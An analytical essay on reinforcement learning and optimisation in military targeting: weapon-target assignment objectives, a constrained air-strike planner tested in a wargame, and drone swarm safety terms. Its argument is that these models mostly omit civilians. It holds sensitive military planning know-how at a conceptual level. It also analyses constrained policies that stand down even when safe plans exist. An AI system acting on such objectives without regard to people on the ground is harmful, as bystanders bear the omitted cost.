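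Mammadov and colleagues attribute the reduction in collateral damage to better use of resources and greater precision. This is partly plausible, because a plan with fewer shots has fewer chances to hit the wrong thing. But the cost in their objective is the cost of using the weapon, which may have little to do with the size of its blast. If a cheap rocket with a large warhead and an expensive guided missile with a small one are equally likely to destroy a target, the algorithm picks the rocket. The platforms also share only an identifying number and a value for each target, so a nearby school could affect the other platforms' bids only if somebody had already adjusted the value to account for it.

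Chinese-language papers include other terms in the objective. *Multi-Stage Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Based on Improved Reinforcement Learning* combines three aims: eliminating threats, defending a base and coordinating resources between successive waves. Its constraints concern timing, such as how long a weapon needs between shots. Wang, Yan and colleagues, in *Optimal Allocation Algorithm of Firepower Resources Based on the Damage Characteristics*, try to use few missiles, strike promptly, lower the probability of interception and keep the missiles' trajectories from crossing. The last aim is a kind of safety term, but it protects the missiles from one another. In Taiwan, 萬 and 萬, in *軍事作業研究之火協作戰效能綜述*, a review of research on fire support, describe the commander's task as getting the most damage to targets for the least use of weapons. This nearly restates the classical formula, with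 a penalty for weapon use added.

### Defending a city

The same formula can measure danger to civilians when the targets are incoming missiles. In the two-weapon example, suppose one missile is heading for a district of 10,000 people and the other for a district of 6,000. If the values are the districts' populations in thousands, the surviving value is the expected number of residents, in thousands, whose district a missile reaches. A defender who minimizes it is protecting civilians, so mission success and civilian protection coincide. In an attack, the value measures what the enemy stands to lose, and the presence of people who live near the target neither raises nor lowers it.

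For the defender, too, the coincidence depends on who sets the values and why. Suppose the first missile is heading for an air base worth 10 and the second for a town worth 6, and the defender has only one weapon left. Firing at the first missile leaves a total of 11 and firing at the second leaves 13. The formula minimizes this total, so it protects the air base. A government might have good reasons for that choice, for instance if aircraft from the base protect several other towns. But the choice follows from the two assigned values, and nobody can tell from the algorithm's performance whether those values reflect lives.

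Palmas's policy for defending against a drone swarm has the same dependence. The three zones have values of 2, 5 and 10, so a hit on the most valuable zone counts five times as much as an identical hit on the least valuable. Palmas lists among the policy's learned strategies a focus on "sacrificial zones in order to shield high-value targets". This is triage if the values reflect how many people are in each zone, but if they reflect military worth, the policy may let drones through to a housing estate to save a radar station.

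The fall in average damage that Palmas reports can't settle this, because the damage is a weighted total over the three zones. Suppose ten identical drones hit the zone worth 10 and five hit the zone worth 2, for a loss of 110. If a new policy lets six hit the first zone and twenty hit the second, the loss falls to 100, although the less valuable zone takes four times as many hits. Nothing suggests that Palmas's policy caused a shift this large, but a lower total doesn't rule it out. The total also leaves out falling debris, which could injure people in a real city even when no drone gets through.

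Norkin's models for defending infrastructure count intercepted targets, the cost of weapons and the damage to the defended sites. Another version minimizes the probability that the sites suffer damage. Success by this measure will often help civilians, for example when the site is a power station that heats their homes. But the models count this benefit only through the value of the site, so a hospital and an ammunition factory with the same value get the same protection. The measures in earlier work are even less directly tied to what the defense is for. *An Intelligent Algorithm for Solving Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares RL methods for air defense by how often the defending side wins the simulated battle, its total reward and how efficiently it uses its weapons.

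The German system of Autenrieb and Ostermann raises a different difficulty, because no equation shows how it trades one site against another. Conventional methods score each pairing of interceptor and missile by distance, relative speed, the missile's threat level and its relevance to the mission, such as how close it is to a defended site, and fixed weights set how much each factor matters. Autenrieb and Ostermann give the same kind of information to a language model and let it choose the assignments without weights, because fixed weights work badly when the situation changes. Readers can still check what information the model receives, and it doesn't include people on the ground unless they are at a defended site. Learning how the model uses that information would require testing it on cases where a military site and a populated one compete for the last interceptor.

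### Models that include collateral damage

A short search in English and Chinese did find allocation research that counts collateral damage, but it comes from operations research (the mathematics of planning and logistics) and doesn't use RL. For example, *Effect-based weapon-target assignment with minimised collateral damage* (Bogdanowicz, Tolano and Patel, 2016) describes an algorithm that achieves the desired effect on each target while minimising overkill (damage beyond the desired effect) and collateral damage.

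Bogdanowicz and colleagues start from almost the same point as Lee and colleagues did ten years later, with a person stating the desired effect and a program selecting the weapons. Both systems penalize overkill, but Bogdanowicz and colleagues also treat collateral damage as a separate quantity, while Lee and colleagues' reward has no term for it. With a separate quantity, two allocations that do equal damage to the target can be scored differently if one would also damage the house next door.

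Dillenburger (2012), a dissertation for the US Air Force's graduate school, makes minimizing collateral damage the main objective. The method is mostly for airdrops of supplies, which can kill people and wreck property when they land in the wrong place. It looks for the drop location that does the least harm while keeping a high probability that the right people recover the supplies. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which success is the objective and harm is at most a constraint. Dropping food is an easier case than dropping bombs because the load isn't meant to do any damage.

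The search found no RL program for allocating weapons whose objective includes a term for collateral damage. It was too brief to show that none exists, and it did not cover Korean-language work. The closest RL work is Maathuis's on proportionality, which includes collateral damage but classifies engagements instead of assigning weapons to them.

Part of the reason may be the way researchers compare algorithms. They have to show that a new method beats older ones on the same problem, so they keep the same objective. Pytlak and colleagues test theirs on three public collections of problems, all written for the classical formula. Mammadov and colleagues compare their algorithm with only two others, whose formulations are close enough to their own, and leave out several recent rivals because they solve different versions of the problem. A researcher who added civilians to the objective would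 have fewer published results to compare with, and the new algorithm might look worse on the measures that other papers report. Researchers may therefore have left civilians out without deciding that they don't matter.

### What vetting the targets would have to settle

Researchers who work on allocation can reasonably reply that their program comes late in a longer process, after other people have decided what may be attacked. Pytlak and colleagues place allocation third in a cycle of four tasks, after threat assessment and target selection and before a check on the results. On this view, leaving civilians out of the sum is a division of labor, just as a program that schedules operating rooms doesn't decide who needs surgery.

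The reply assumes that someone checks for civilians earlier in the process. Pytlak and colleagues describe earlier tasks that estimate what kind of object is approaching, how likely it is to strike a protected site, and which objects to shoot down first if there are too many. Algorithms do much of this by inferring an object's type and intent from its flight path and behavior. An obvious danger in air defense is that they mistake an airliner for an attacker. The allocation program would then receive the airliner as another target with a value, and a more effective program would be more likely to get it shot down.

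Vetting must also still be correct when the weapon arrives. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, by the American research organization CNA, suggests using AI to watch for people who enter the area around a target, because forces may fixate on the target and miss them, and to detect changes since the original collateral damage estimate. In Gaudet and colleagues' scenario, individual targets may have no prior approval at all. The researchers want the attack to be fully autonomous because commanders may know little about the location or makeup of mobile enemy forces, so the missiles have to identify and value targets themselves.

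Even a correct and up-to-date list of lawful targets does not show how much harm an attack on each one will do. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in an Urban Environment* describes Hamas fighters in Gaza as dressing like civilians and operating from civilian buildings, which makes it very hard to hit military targets precisely while limiting the harm around them. In such places, the harm depends heavily on which weapons are used and how many, and an allocation program makes those choices after the targets have been vetted. The reply is therefore strongest when the people who approve a target also specify which weapons are acceptable against it. Lee and colleagues' ban on using certain ammunition against certain targets could include such limits, provided that whoever wrote the list considered harm to nearby civilians as well as wasted shells.

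## A test of safety limits in air strike planning

A November 2026 experiment by Bagci and colleagues is the clearest recent test of explicit limits in a military RL system. They state their limits separately from the reward, whereas allocation research usually combines everything a commander wants into one sum. They allow a violation rate of 5% and check on new missions whether each trained policy stays within it. To their knowledge, earlier work on planning air missions had not done this. One project they cite, RAND's *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, trained programs to work together in highly simplified missions against air defenses.

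For each mission, the policy chooses one plan, made up of six settings with 8,640 possible combinations. A scripted program then flies the plan in a wargame simulator, which produces a reward and a cost.

### The reward and the three limits

The policy earns up to 0.40 for destroying the targets and up to 0.35 for bringing the crewed aircraft home. Smaller terms cover factors such as fuel use and time spent within range of working defenses. Losing expendable aircraft lowers the reward by at most 0.08. A policy that stands down keeps all its aircraft and earns about 0.34.

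The reward alone would let a policy trade aircrew for targets. When six crewed aircraft fly, losing one lowers the reward by about 0.058 (0.35 / 6), and destroying another 15% of the target value makes up for it. The cost is there to prevent such trades. It is 1 if a mission breaks any of three limits and 0 otherwise:

- At least 90% of the crewed aircraft must survive.
- Every surviving crewed aircraft must return with at least 15% of its fuel.
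- No crewed aircraft may enter closed airspace.

Each scenario has four or six crewed aircraft, so losing one leaves at most 83% of them, and the first limit in effect allows no losses. Bagci and colleagues describe the limits as non-negotiable, but survival depends partly on chance, and a policy that attacks cannot guarantee it. They therefore allow a violation in one mission out of 20.

### 200 missions and a 95% bound

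The researchers used the commercial wargame *Command: Modern Operations* as their simulator. They wrote five scenarios with fictional sides on real terrain and compared seven methods. One is PPO, a standard RL algorithm, with no constraint. Four limit the average cost: a Lagrangian method, the same method with a mask over closed airspace, CPO, and FOCOPS, a simpler relative of CPO. ASCPO limits an upper estimate of the cost. The last, the researchers' own HardNet-PPO, chooses only among plans that pass a check by a learned risk model.

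Every method had 8,000 training missions and three separate training runs with different random seeds, because luck in the early trials can change what a policy learns. The researchers then tested each of the 21 trained policies on 200 new missions in each of five scenarios, or 3,000 tests per method. The scenarios were the same as in training, but the defenses and targets were in different positions.

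A count of violations in 200 missions gives only an estimate of the true rate, so Bagci and colleagues also calculate a 95% upper bound for every policy in every scenario. A policy whose true violation rate is exactly at the 5% limit has a 2.6% chance of four or fewer violations in 200 missions, and a 6.2% chance of five or fewer. Four violations are therefore few enough to rule out a rate of 5% or more at the 95% confidence level, but five are not. With no violations in 200 missions, the upper bound is still 1.5%, because a policy with that rate would complete all 200 without a violation one time in twenty.

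The test is hard to pass. A policy with a true rate of 3%, well within the limit, would pass, with four or fewer violations, only about 28% of the time. Bagci and colleagues call such a failure inconclusive, and they treat an estimate above 5% as proof of a breach only if there are at least 16 violations. They fixed these criteria before training any policy on the five scenarios, so they could not pick a more lenient test after seeing the results. But each bound applies to a single test, and with so many tests a few policies could pass by luck.

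### Results for the recommended plans

The main results use the plan to which each policy assigned the highest probability, which is the one a planning tool would recommend. The last column gives the highest violation rate that any of a method's three policies had in any one scenario.

| Method | Mean reward | Missions deferred | Violations in 3,000 tests | Worst rate in one scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
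| PPO, no constraint | 0.686 | 0% | 1,325 | 100% |
| Lagrangian | 0.581 | 27% | 12 | 5.0% |
| Lagrangian with mask | 0.570 | 20% | 203 | 76.5% |
| CPO | 0.497 | 55% | 50 | 17.0% |
| FOCOPS | 0.500 | 47% | 12 | 4.5% |
| ASCPO | 0.349 | 95% | 25 | 10.0% |
| HardNet-PPO | 0.574 | 26% | 16 | 2.5% |

The unconstrained policies broke a limit in 44% of their tests. Of the 1,325 violations, 1,000 were entries into closed airspace and 325 were losses of crewed aircraft. In one scenario, all three policies flew through closed airspace in every test. Their inputs included its location, but their reward had no penalty for entering it, and the forbidden routes scored slightly higher than the permitted ones they had found. HardNet-PPO stayed out of the closed airspace in that scenario, and its reward was only about 0.035 lower.

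A limit on average cost allows violations to concentrate in one scenario, and this happened with two of the policies trained under such a limit. One CPO policy had violations in 3.4% of its tests overall, within the 5% budget, but all of them occurred in one scenario, where the rate was 17%. One of the masked Lagrangian policies had a rate of 3.9% overall and 19.5% in its worst scenario. One other run of each method stayed within 5% in every scenario, so whether violations concentrate depends partly on luck in training. The overall rate also depends on which scenarios the researchers chose to include, and adding a few easy ones would lower it without making the dangerous mission safer.

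The mask kept every masked Lagrangian policy out of closed airspace in all tests, but meeting that limit did not mean meeting the others. The masked method had 203 violations, against 12 for the plain one, because two of its policies kept losing aircraft in a single scenario.

HardNet-PPO stayed at or below 2.5% in every scenario in all three runs. But on recommended plans alone, it did no better than the plain Lagrangian method or FOCOPS, which had 12 violations each, compared with 16 for HardNet-PPO. It has an advantage when a tool also offers alternatives. Bagci and colleagues tested plans drawn at random from each policy according to the probabilities it gave them. Violations rose to 174 for the Lagrangian method and 87 for FOCOPS, but only to 19 for HardNet-PPO, which gives no probability to any plan outside the approved set. The other methods had left some probability on dangerous plans,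 partly because 8,000 missions were too few for them to finish learning.

About three quarters of the drop from 1,325 violations to 16 comes from fewer violations of closed airspace, and HardNet-PPO includes a mask that blocks the main strike group's routes through that airspace. The researchers did not test an unconstrained policy with the same mask, so it is unclear how much of the improvement the mask, a simple check against a map, would have achieved by itself.

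### Why the constrained policies stood down

In two of the scenarios, Basin Ridge and Narrow Sea, the constrained policies seldom attacked, even though acceptable plans existed. The unconstrained method had three runs in each scenario, and three of the six runs found plans that destroyed most of the target value and broke no limit in any of the 200 tests. The other three runs settled on plans that broke a limit in nearly every mission.

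The unconstrained method found the good plans after trying many bad ones. At the worst point in training, about two thirds of its missions in the scenario had a violation. HardNet-PPO cannot go through such a phase because it may try unapproved plans in a scenario only while violations there stay below about 5% of the missions flown. Each new violation therefore stops the experiments for roughly 20 missions.

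In Basin Ridge, this rule allowed about 60 violations over 1,200 missions. In one of the three runs, the policy attacked in only 58 missions and broke a limit in 55 of them. In another, it attacked in 64 and broke a limit in 54. Bad plans had used up nearly the whole allowance, and the risk model never received the dozens of trials without violations that it needed to pass a good plan. In the remaining run, the early experiments happened to include better plans. The policy attacked 301 times with 46 violations, and in the last phase of training it attacked in 397 of 400 missions without any.

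Bagci and colleagues suspect that something similar happened to the methods that limit the average, but they offer this only as a hypothesis. Standing down is easy to learn because it never breaks a limit, keeps almost all of the reward for survival, and accounts for 2,304 of the 8,640 possible plans. The researchers expect that a larger training budget, or experiments aimed at plans whose risk is uncertain, would reduce the problem.

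They also count HardNet-PPO's low rate of violations during training, about 4% of missions, as an advantage. This advantage is doubtful in a simulator, because the allowance that kept the rate low also kept two of the three policies from finding a good plan in Basin Ridge.

### Deferral as a result

For comparison, Bagci and colleagues also tested a rule that always defers. It had no violations in 1,000 missions, so no trained policy beats it on violation rate alone. They therefore report how often each policy deferred, and they argue that a violation rate without this figure favors a program that does nothing. ASCPO, for example, had 25 violations to CPO's 50, but it deferred in 95% of its tests because it had failed to learn. When the researchers drew plans at random from its policies, 18% of the missions broke a limit.

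The deferral rate includes missions that never launched, missions that launched and turned back, and missions in which the strike group was lost before it could decide whether to attack. None of the 14,567 tests without a launch had a violation. Of the 1,695 that launched but did not go through with the attack, 386 had one, or about 23%. Aircrew can therefore still die in a mission counted as "deferred", although most of these violations were ASCPO's.

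The approval process screened the plan for risk but not for usefulness, so an attack could go ahead and still achieve nothing. In Narrow Sea, one HardNet-PPO policy attacked in all 200 tests, never broke a limit and never destroyed a target. Its violation and deferral rates were both zero, and only the damage figures showed the failure.

Deferral also accounts for most of the reward lost under the limits. HardNet-PPO earned 0.574 on average, compared with 0.686 for the unconstrained method. Three runs in each of five scenarios give 15 cases to compare. In the ten where HardNet-PPO attacked effectively, it earned 0.690, compared with 0.692 for the unconstrained method, and committed 16 violations in 2,000 tests, compared with 733. In the other five it earned about 0.34, roughly what it would get for staying at home. Bagci and colleagues conclude that where a constrained method attacks effectively,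 "safety is almost free." That is true of the ten cases, but these are by definition the ones in which HardNet-PPO had found a good plan. A planner who doesn't know in advance whether the search will succeed has to expect the average over all 15.

The program may recommend standing down because no safe plan exists, or because one exists but the program has not yet approved it. The recommendation looks the same in both cases, but more simulation can reduce deferrals only in the second.

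### What the wargame can show

Bagci and colleagues call their simulator high-fidelity because it models the individual sensors, weapons and engagements in a mission using a large public database. That detail does not guarantee that the simulation is accurate. UK Strategic Command's *New wargaming and analysis software for Defence* (2024) announces a one-year contract for the professional edition of this family of wargames and describes its simulations as "realistic and accurate".

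Australian defense scientists were more guarded after a trial in 2021. In *Command Professional Edition*, Hagley, Lo and colleagues used the professional edition of the game's predecessor to rerun a Falklands War engagement in which Argentine aircraft sank a British ship. With the original weapons, no ship sank in 69 of 100 runs. The real sinking doesn't show that these odds are wrong, since it may have been an unlikely outcome. But Hagley and colleagues warned against taking their results as support for the tool's validity, because they had not tried to validate its models. They advised users to check its results against authoritative models and data.

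A policy's measured violation rate therefore applies to the wargame, and the 95% bound covers only random variation between simulated missions. If the simulated defenses are less effective than real ones, 200 missions without a violation are weak evidence about the losses to expect, and flying another 2,000 in the same simulator would not help. Bagci and colleagues list the use of a single simulator as a limitation and suggest repeating the work in others. That would be a useful check, although it could miss errors that the simulators share.

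The policies had learned little more than one fixed plan for each scenario. In 72 of the 105 tests of a policy in a scenario, the policy recommended exactly the same plan for all 200 missions, even though the positions of the defenses and targets varied. The tests show that these plans tolerate some changes in position, but not how a policy would perform in a new scenario, because every test used one of the five scenarios it had trained on.

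Three training runs are also too few to rank the best three constrained methods, because their average rewards differ by at most 0.011, while separate runs of the same method differ by 0.06 to 0.08. Bagci and colleagues acknowledge the small simulation budget. They leave for future work a version with several decisions per mission and a trial with planning staff to test how useful the plans are in practice.

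### Whom the limits protect

Two of the three limits protect the side's own forces. The survival limit applies to its crewed aircraft, and the fuel reserve helps them get home. The fuel limit made almost no difference, since policies broke it in only 10 of 42,000 tests. Losing expendable aircraft lowers the reward a little but never counts as a violation, so these two limits protect only crews and the aircraft carrying them.

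Closed airspace is harder to classify. Bagci and colleagues write that the rules of engagement forbid entering it, without saying whom the rule protects. In one scenario, the closed area lies beyond a border. International law bars a country at war from sending its military aircraft into a neutral state's airspace, so this limit might protect a neutral country and its residents. In another, the closed area is a circle that some routes across the sea pass through. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Airspace Control* (2024) lists several purposes of airspace control, including reducing the risk of unintended attacks on friendly, civil and neutral aircraft. The circle might therefore keep the strike force away from airliners or out of its own side's line of fire.

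The researchers' method of counting violations suits some of these purposes better than others. The cost includes only the time that crewed aircraft spend in closed airspace. An expendable aircraft or a missile that crosses the same area adds nothing to the cost, although it could also hit an airliner. HardNet-PPO's record of no entries in 6,000 tests therefore covers only crewed aircraft.

The model Bagci and colleagues describe does not account for civilians on the ground, so people near a target affect neither the plan nor its score. The policy receives 304 numbers about the aircraft, the defenses, the targets, the closed airspace and the general conditions of the mission. For each target, these include its position, its priority and how hard it is to destroy, but nothing about who lives or works nearby. The reward is based on damage to the target, and the cost is based on the three limits.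 A mission ends when the aircraft are home or time runs out.

The researchers may well assume that somebody has already checked the targets, all of which are military in the five scenarios. They probably could have included civilians in the wargame. In a post on the publisher's forum, *How closely do you obey orders?*, a player mentions that some of the game's scenarios penalize shooting civilians. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that the researchers chose to leave civilians out of their model.

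In this study, a policy stands down because of danger to the aircraft or a closed route, never because of danger to people near the target, although those people still benefit when it does. In the three scenarios where good plans were easier to find, the constrained methods other than ASCPO attacked in 42 of 45 cases. The better exploration that Bagci and colleagues propose would turn more of the remaining deferrals into attacks. By their measures that would be an improvement, no matter how many people on the ground the extra attacks harmed.

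## Drone swarms: collisions, losses and expendable machines

Bagci and colleagues' strike planner treats the loss of a crewed aircraft as a violation and the loss of an expendable one as a small deduction. A drone swarm is uncrewed, so a safety term that protects it protects machines rather than crews. Researchers still call many swarm methods safe, which can mean, depending on the paper, that the drones keep clear of one another, avoid obstacles, stay out of an enemy's reach or defend a place on the ground.

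### Training several drones at once

One way to train a swarm is to treat it as a single machine, with one policy that moves every drone. *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (Lourenço and Grilo, 2025) does this with four drones that have to keep their radio links working while a transmitter jams them. This approach gets harder with more drones because the number of possible combined moves grows quickly. If each drone has nine possible moves, four drones have 6,561 combinations and ten have about 3.5 billion. A single policy also has to receive every drone's observations and send orders back, and jamming can block both.

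Multi-agent RL instead gives each drone its own policy, often a copy of the same network. Each policy acts on what its drone can sense or receive from neighboring drones. According to *Decentralized Consensus Inference-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Constrained UAV Pursuit-Evasion Game* (2025), practical systems still rely heavily on MAPPO, a multi-agent version of the standard PPO algorithm, because it is stable and efficient.

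*Safe Heterogeneous Multi-Agent RL with Communication Regularization for Coordinated Target Acquisition* (Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues, 2026) uses MAPPO with a shared critic, a second network that receives all the machines' observations during training and predicts future reward. Training makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it turns out worse. In flight, each machine uses only its own policy, without the critic. Researchers call this centralized training with decentralized execution. It makes learning more stable, but a drone in flight still can't avoid something that its sensors don't detect and other machines don't report.

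The designer also has to decide whether the drones share one reward or earn separate ones, and this can change how often they crash. Consider two delivery drones that reach a narrow gap between buildings at the same moment. If one goes and the other waits, they earn 10 and 8. If both wait, they lose more time and earn 7 each. If both go, they collide and lose 20 each. They run copies of the same policy and can't communicate, so each goes with the same probability p. Their expected total is

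−40p² + 18 · 2p(1 − p) + 14(1 − p)²

With a shared reward, training should look for the p that maximizes this total, about 6.5%. Both drones then go and crash in 0.4% of encounters. With separate rewards, training may not settle. If it does, it settles at a p of about 9.7%, where neither drone can gain by changing only its own behavior, and they crash in 0.9% of encounters. The crash rate more than doubles because each drone's reward counts only its own wreck. If the drones could coordinate so that one of them always gives way, they would earn the full 18 and never crash.

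Shared rewards have their own drawback, which is that every drone gets the same credit whether it helped or not, so in a large swarm it is hard to tell which drone's action made the difference. Calzolari and colleagues give each machine its own reward. In *Research on reinforcement learning-based safe decision-making methodology for multiple unmanned aerial vehicles*, Yue, Yang and colleagues (2023) train three drones one after another rather than jointly, starting each from the previous drone's network. The later drones get a success reward only if the earlier ones have also done their jobs.

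### Keeping the drones apart

Lourenço and Grilo tested their jammed swarm under three rules: collisions were always allowed, forbidden at the end of each stage of the flight, or always forbidden. They compared RL with two models that learn by copying examples.

| Rule on collisions | RL: average link capacity (bits per second) | RL: collision rate | Nearest-neighbor model: collision rate | Random forest: collision rate |
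|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissible | 21,200,000 | – | – | – |
| Forbidden at the end of a stage | 5,300 | 0% | 26% | 52% |
| Forbidden at every moment | 4,890 | 0% | 25% | 95% |

The swarm performed best by far when it could collide, but the large loss of performance under the safer rules is probably a product of the simulation. Drones that overlap under the permissive rule keep flying, and the modelled signals get stronger as drones get closer, so the easiest way to get a very strong link is to put the drones almost on top of one another, which no real swarm could do. Comparing the two stricter rules is fairer, and there the extra protection reduced average link capacity by about 8%.

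The strictest rule made learning harder. When Lourenço and Grilo began to vary the starting positions, the reward under that rule fell and became unstable, but the policy still had no collisions in the tests. It therefore ranks first of the three policies if "safe" means avoiding collisions, but last if it means stable training.

Training a swarm on safe examples does not guarantee that it will be safe. The copying models learned from solutions found by a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly combines and alters its best solutions. Under the stricter rules those solutions had no collisions, but the models' copies did. A slightly inaccurate copy of a safe formation can put two drones in the same place, and the training penalized this no more than any other small error.

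Zero collisions among four drones is also a modest result. The model is a flat map, and Lourenço and Grilo elsewhere assume that the drones fly at different altitudes, so a "collision" means that two drones come too close on the map. Four drones make six pairs, and a swarm of 200 makes 19,900. Most of those 19,900 pairs are never near each other, but far more pairs could collide than in a group of four.

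The title of Calzolari and colleagues' paper sounds more military than its content is. The "targets" are landmarks at random places in a simulated square ten meters wide, and a robot acquires one by coming within a meter and a half of it. The robot team consists of two that fly and one that drives. The researchers, at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, intend the work for surveillance, exploration and search and rescue.

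Safety here means that the robots don't hit one another. Before each move, a filter calculates everywhere each neighbor could be by the end of the step, and scales back the robot's intended action until its path avoids all those places. The filter can cut a flying robot's thrust to zero but can't reverse it, and a robot with no thrust keeps coasting. If the robot is already closing fast on a neighbor, the filter may have no safe action left.

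Calzolari and colleagues ran 200 simulated tests and reported how many of the three landmarks the robots reached, usually one or two, but not how often the robots collided. Some indirect evidence suggests that collisions were rare. Adding a collision penalty to the reward hardly changed the learning curves, whereas frequent collisions would have lowered the total reward. A direct count would have been more convincing and easy to provide.

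### Landing in a crowd

A civilian system that lands drones among people should model those people. In *SafeSwarm*, Tadevosyan, Osipenko and colleagues (2025) promise landings in "dense crowds", but their obstacles are simple shapes that stay still. The researchers, at Skoltech in Moscow, state that they treat the crowd's movement as negligible.

A drone earns reward for getting close to its landing pad. It loses a fixed amount for hitting an obstacle and also loses reward for flying fast near obstacles or the pad. The speed penalty would make sense around real people, because a slow impact does less harm. The reward as written has no separate term for hitting another drone, although, according to the paper's summary, the system also avoids collisions between drones.

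In simulation, 95% of landings on a fixed pad succeeded, compared with 91.67% for an earlier system. With a moving pad, the figures were 80% and 75%. In five real indoor flights, a small drone started three meters from its pad with three obstacles in the way, and 80% of the landings succeeded. The comparisons are based on landing success, precision and time. They don't distinguish between missing the pad and flying into an obstacle, the difference that would matter most to a crowd.

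Each obstacle in this model represents a person, and the drone is penalized for hitting one. A fixed post is a reasonable stand-in for someone standing still, but a poor one for a child who runs over to look at the drone. Tadevosyan and colleagues plan to add moving obstacles, which would better represent the people the model is supposed to protect.

### Three drones and a defended target

Yue and colleagues at China's Air Force Engineering University apply their "safe" method to a strike in which three drones with different jobs cooperate until one of them hits a target with a missile. They model each drone's task as a CMDP. A drone gains reward for completing the task and for getting closer to the enemy's position, and loses a little at every time step. It incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends within range of a hazard, meaning an enemy radar site, and the cost budget is 3.

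The stated reason for safety is that losing one drone may make the whole mission fail. The constraint therefore belongs under own-force protection, and its purpose is mission success. In 50 tests, a standard algorithm without the constraint succeeded 98% of the time, with an average radar exposure score of 5.0. The constrained method succeeded 96% of the time, with an average score of 3.0. One more failure in 50 for 40% less radar exposure looks like a good tradeoff for the side that owns the drones. An ordinary Lagrangian method reached the same two figures, so the new method's advantage is faster and steadier training.

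Yue and colleagues also show a problem with fixed penalties. With no penalty for entering a hazard, the drone flew straight through. A moderate penalty made it skirt the edge, a larger one sent it on a wide detour, and the largest kept it out of danger but prevented it from completing its task.

The policy receives five numbers: the drone's two position coordinates, speed, heading and distance from the target. It gets no information about the other two drones, so it can't learn to keep away from them. Neither the reward nor the cost has a term for hitting them. The policy also gets no information about the radar sites. Yue and colleagues randomized the radar layout in training and in the 50 tests, so it is unclear how the policy can tell where the radars are.

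The model also doesn't represent people near the target. Yue and colleagues give an airport as an example of what the enemy's missiles might be defending. Normally a military airfield would be a lawful target and a civilian passenger terminal would not, but the model has only one kind of target, so its safety record would be the same for both.

### Hawks, doves and a base to defend

Other researchers set swarms against each other. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Confrontation with High Uncertainty* (2024) cites earlier studies of such battles, several of which use RL. In the pursuit-evasion game mentioned earlier, a swarm under attack tries to improve its chances of survival. In other work, the swarm defends something on the ground, as Palmas's weapons defend their three zones.

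Beihang University in Beijing has worked on drone swarm combat for years, using models based on birds of prey. Its 2021 patent, *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster cooperative confrontation control method*, describes a simulated battle between two sides of 50 drones, in which one side attacks a base and the other defends it. The program draws up a table of payoffs for the two sides' possible strategies and uses it to find the best mix of strategies. *Hawk-Pigeon Game Tactics for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm Target Defense* (Ruan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) models the defenders on hunting hawks and the attackers on homing pigeons, and compares its method with others by win rate, number of captures and time taken.

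The Wall Street Journal reported on the Beihang work in January 2026. BGR's *China Is Using Predators To Train Their New AI Weapons*, a summary of the Journal's report, says defending drones modeled on hawks neutralized drones modeled on doves in 5.3 seconds, and that the engineers received a patent in April 2024. Inbox.lv's *China Trains AI to Control Weapons Using the Experience of Hawks* adds that the test had five drones on each side.

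Both news reports describe the drones as "trained". The earlier patent and Ruan and colleagues' summary describe game theory and tactics that people designed after studying birds, and neither mentions RL. A later Beihang paper, *Multi-UAV grouping confrontation game method*, also uses game theory, with equations for pursuit and escape. "Trained" may therefore mean only that engineers programmed the drones to imitate hawks, although the method in the 2024 patent could be different.

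The 5.3-second figure measures how quickly one group of machines destroyed another. A faster interception may well protect people at the base, but it may also happen over a town, and Ruan and colleagues' three measures don't account for where the wreckage falls.

### When the drone is expendable

Much of the appeal of uncrewed weapons is that they have no crew to be killed. *Artificial Intelligence Technology and China's Defense System*, from Air University, the US Air Force's center for military education, lists "effectively reducing casualties" first among the things such systems can do. This presumably refers to casualties on the side that flies them.

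Collision avoidance protects an aircraft and any crew on board, but a drone has no crew, and a loitering munition destroys itself anyway if its attack succeeds. If two of these munitions collide on the way to a target, nobody on their own side dies, but two fewer are left for the attack, so avoiding the collision preserves combat power. The Chinese state-owned electronics company CETC openly treats survivability as part of combat effectiveness. Liang (2026) reports in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* that CETC names it first among five abilities that decide whether a swarm is effective in battle, and lists cost-effectiveness among a swarm's key features. A swarm can survive in this sense even if it loses many of its drones.

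Expendability changes what a trained policy does, as the two drones at the gap show. If the drones are cheap, so that each loses 2 in a crash instead of 20, and the shared reward stays the same, the best probability of going rises from 6.5% to about 15% and the crash rate rises from 0.4% to 2.4%. Nearly six times as many wrecks then fall near someone who walks under the gap every day. A collision penalty based on the price of a drone protects bystanders only as long as drones are expensive. A separate measure of harm on the ground, with its own limit, would not weaken as drones got cheaper.

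Expendable machines could arguably be better for civilians. A pilot under fire may shoot early to get away, while a drone can stay, look again and risk destruction to make sure the people below are soldiers. But a drone trained by RL will only do this if the reward or the cost favors it. Yue and colleagues' reward deducts points for every time step, and their cost penalizes time in radar range. A drone that stayed to check its target would lose reward and, if it was in radar range, also use up its safety budget.

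### Mistakes that involve the whole swarm

A swarm can cause harm even when each drone behaves sensibly by itself. If four drones each pick one of four targets at random, at least two of them pick the same target 91% of the time. Copies of one policy with similar views of the scene may do worse, because they tend to make the same choice. This duplication wastes drones, and it can expose people near the target to four explosions when whoever approved the attack expected one. Mammadov and colleagues designed a bidding system that prevents it, but the drones have to exchange messages over radio links, which a jammer can disrupt. Lourenço and Grilo point out that a single broken link can lead to a loss of communication across the whole swarm, and that collisions may follow.

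Drones with working communication links can pass on mistakes as well as corrections. If three drones each mistake a bus for a military truck 2% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are wrong together about eight times in a million. But if two of them accept whatever the first one reports, all three are wrong 2% of the time, and an operator who sees them agree would reasonably feel confident. Such mistakes are harder to catch when the machines learn how to encode their messages. Calzolari and colleagues' robots send each other lists of 16 numbers whose meaning emerges in training, so a person can't read them to find out what a robot got wrong.

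Drones in Yue and colleagues' simulation can't identify the wrong object as the target. One drone has to identify the target before another hits it, but the program counts the identification as complete once the drone is close enough. The 96% success rate therefore assumes perfect recognition, and in a real strike, accurate recognition would be one of the main protections for civilians.

People may have little time to step in. BGR mentions Chinese demonstrations in which a single soldier launched and controlled 200 drones. In the hawk-and-dove test, the defenders destroyed about one drone a second. At that speed, one person can start or stop a swarm but can hardly review each attack.

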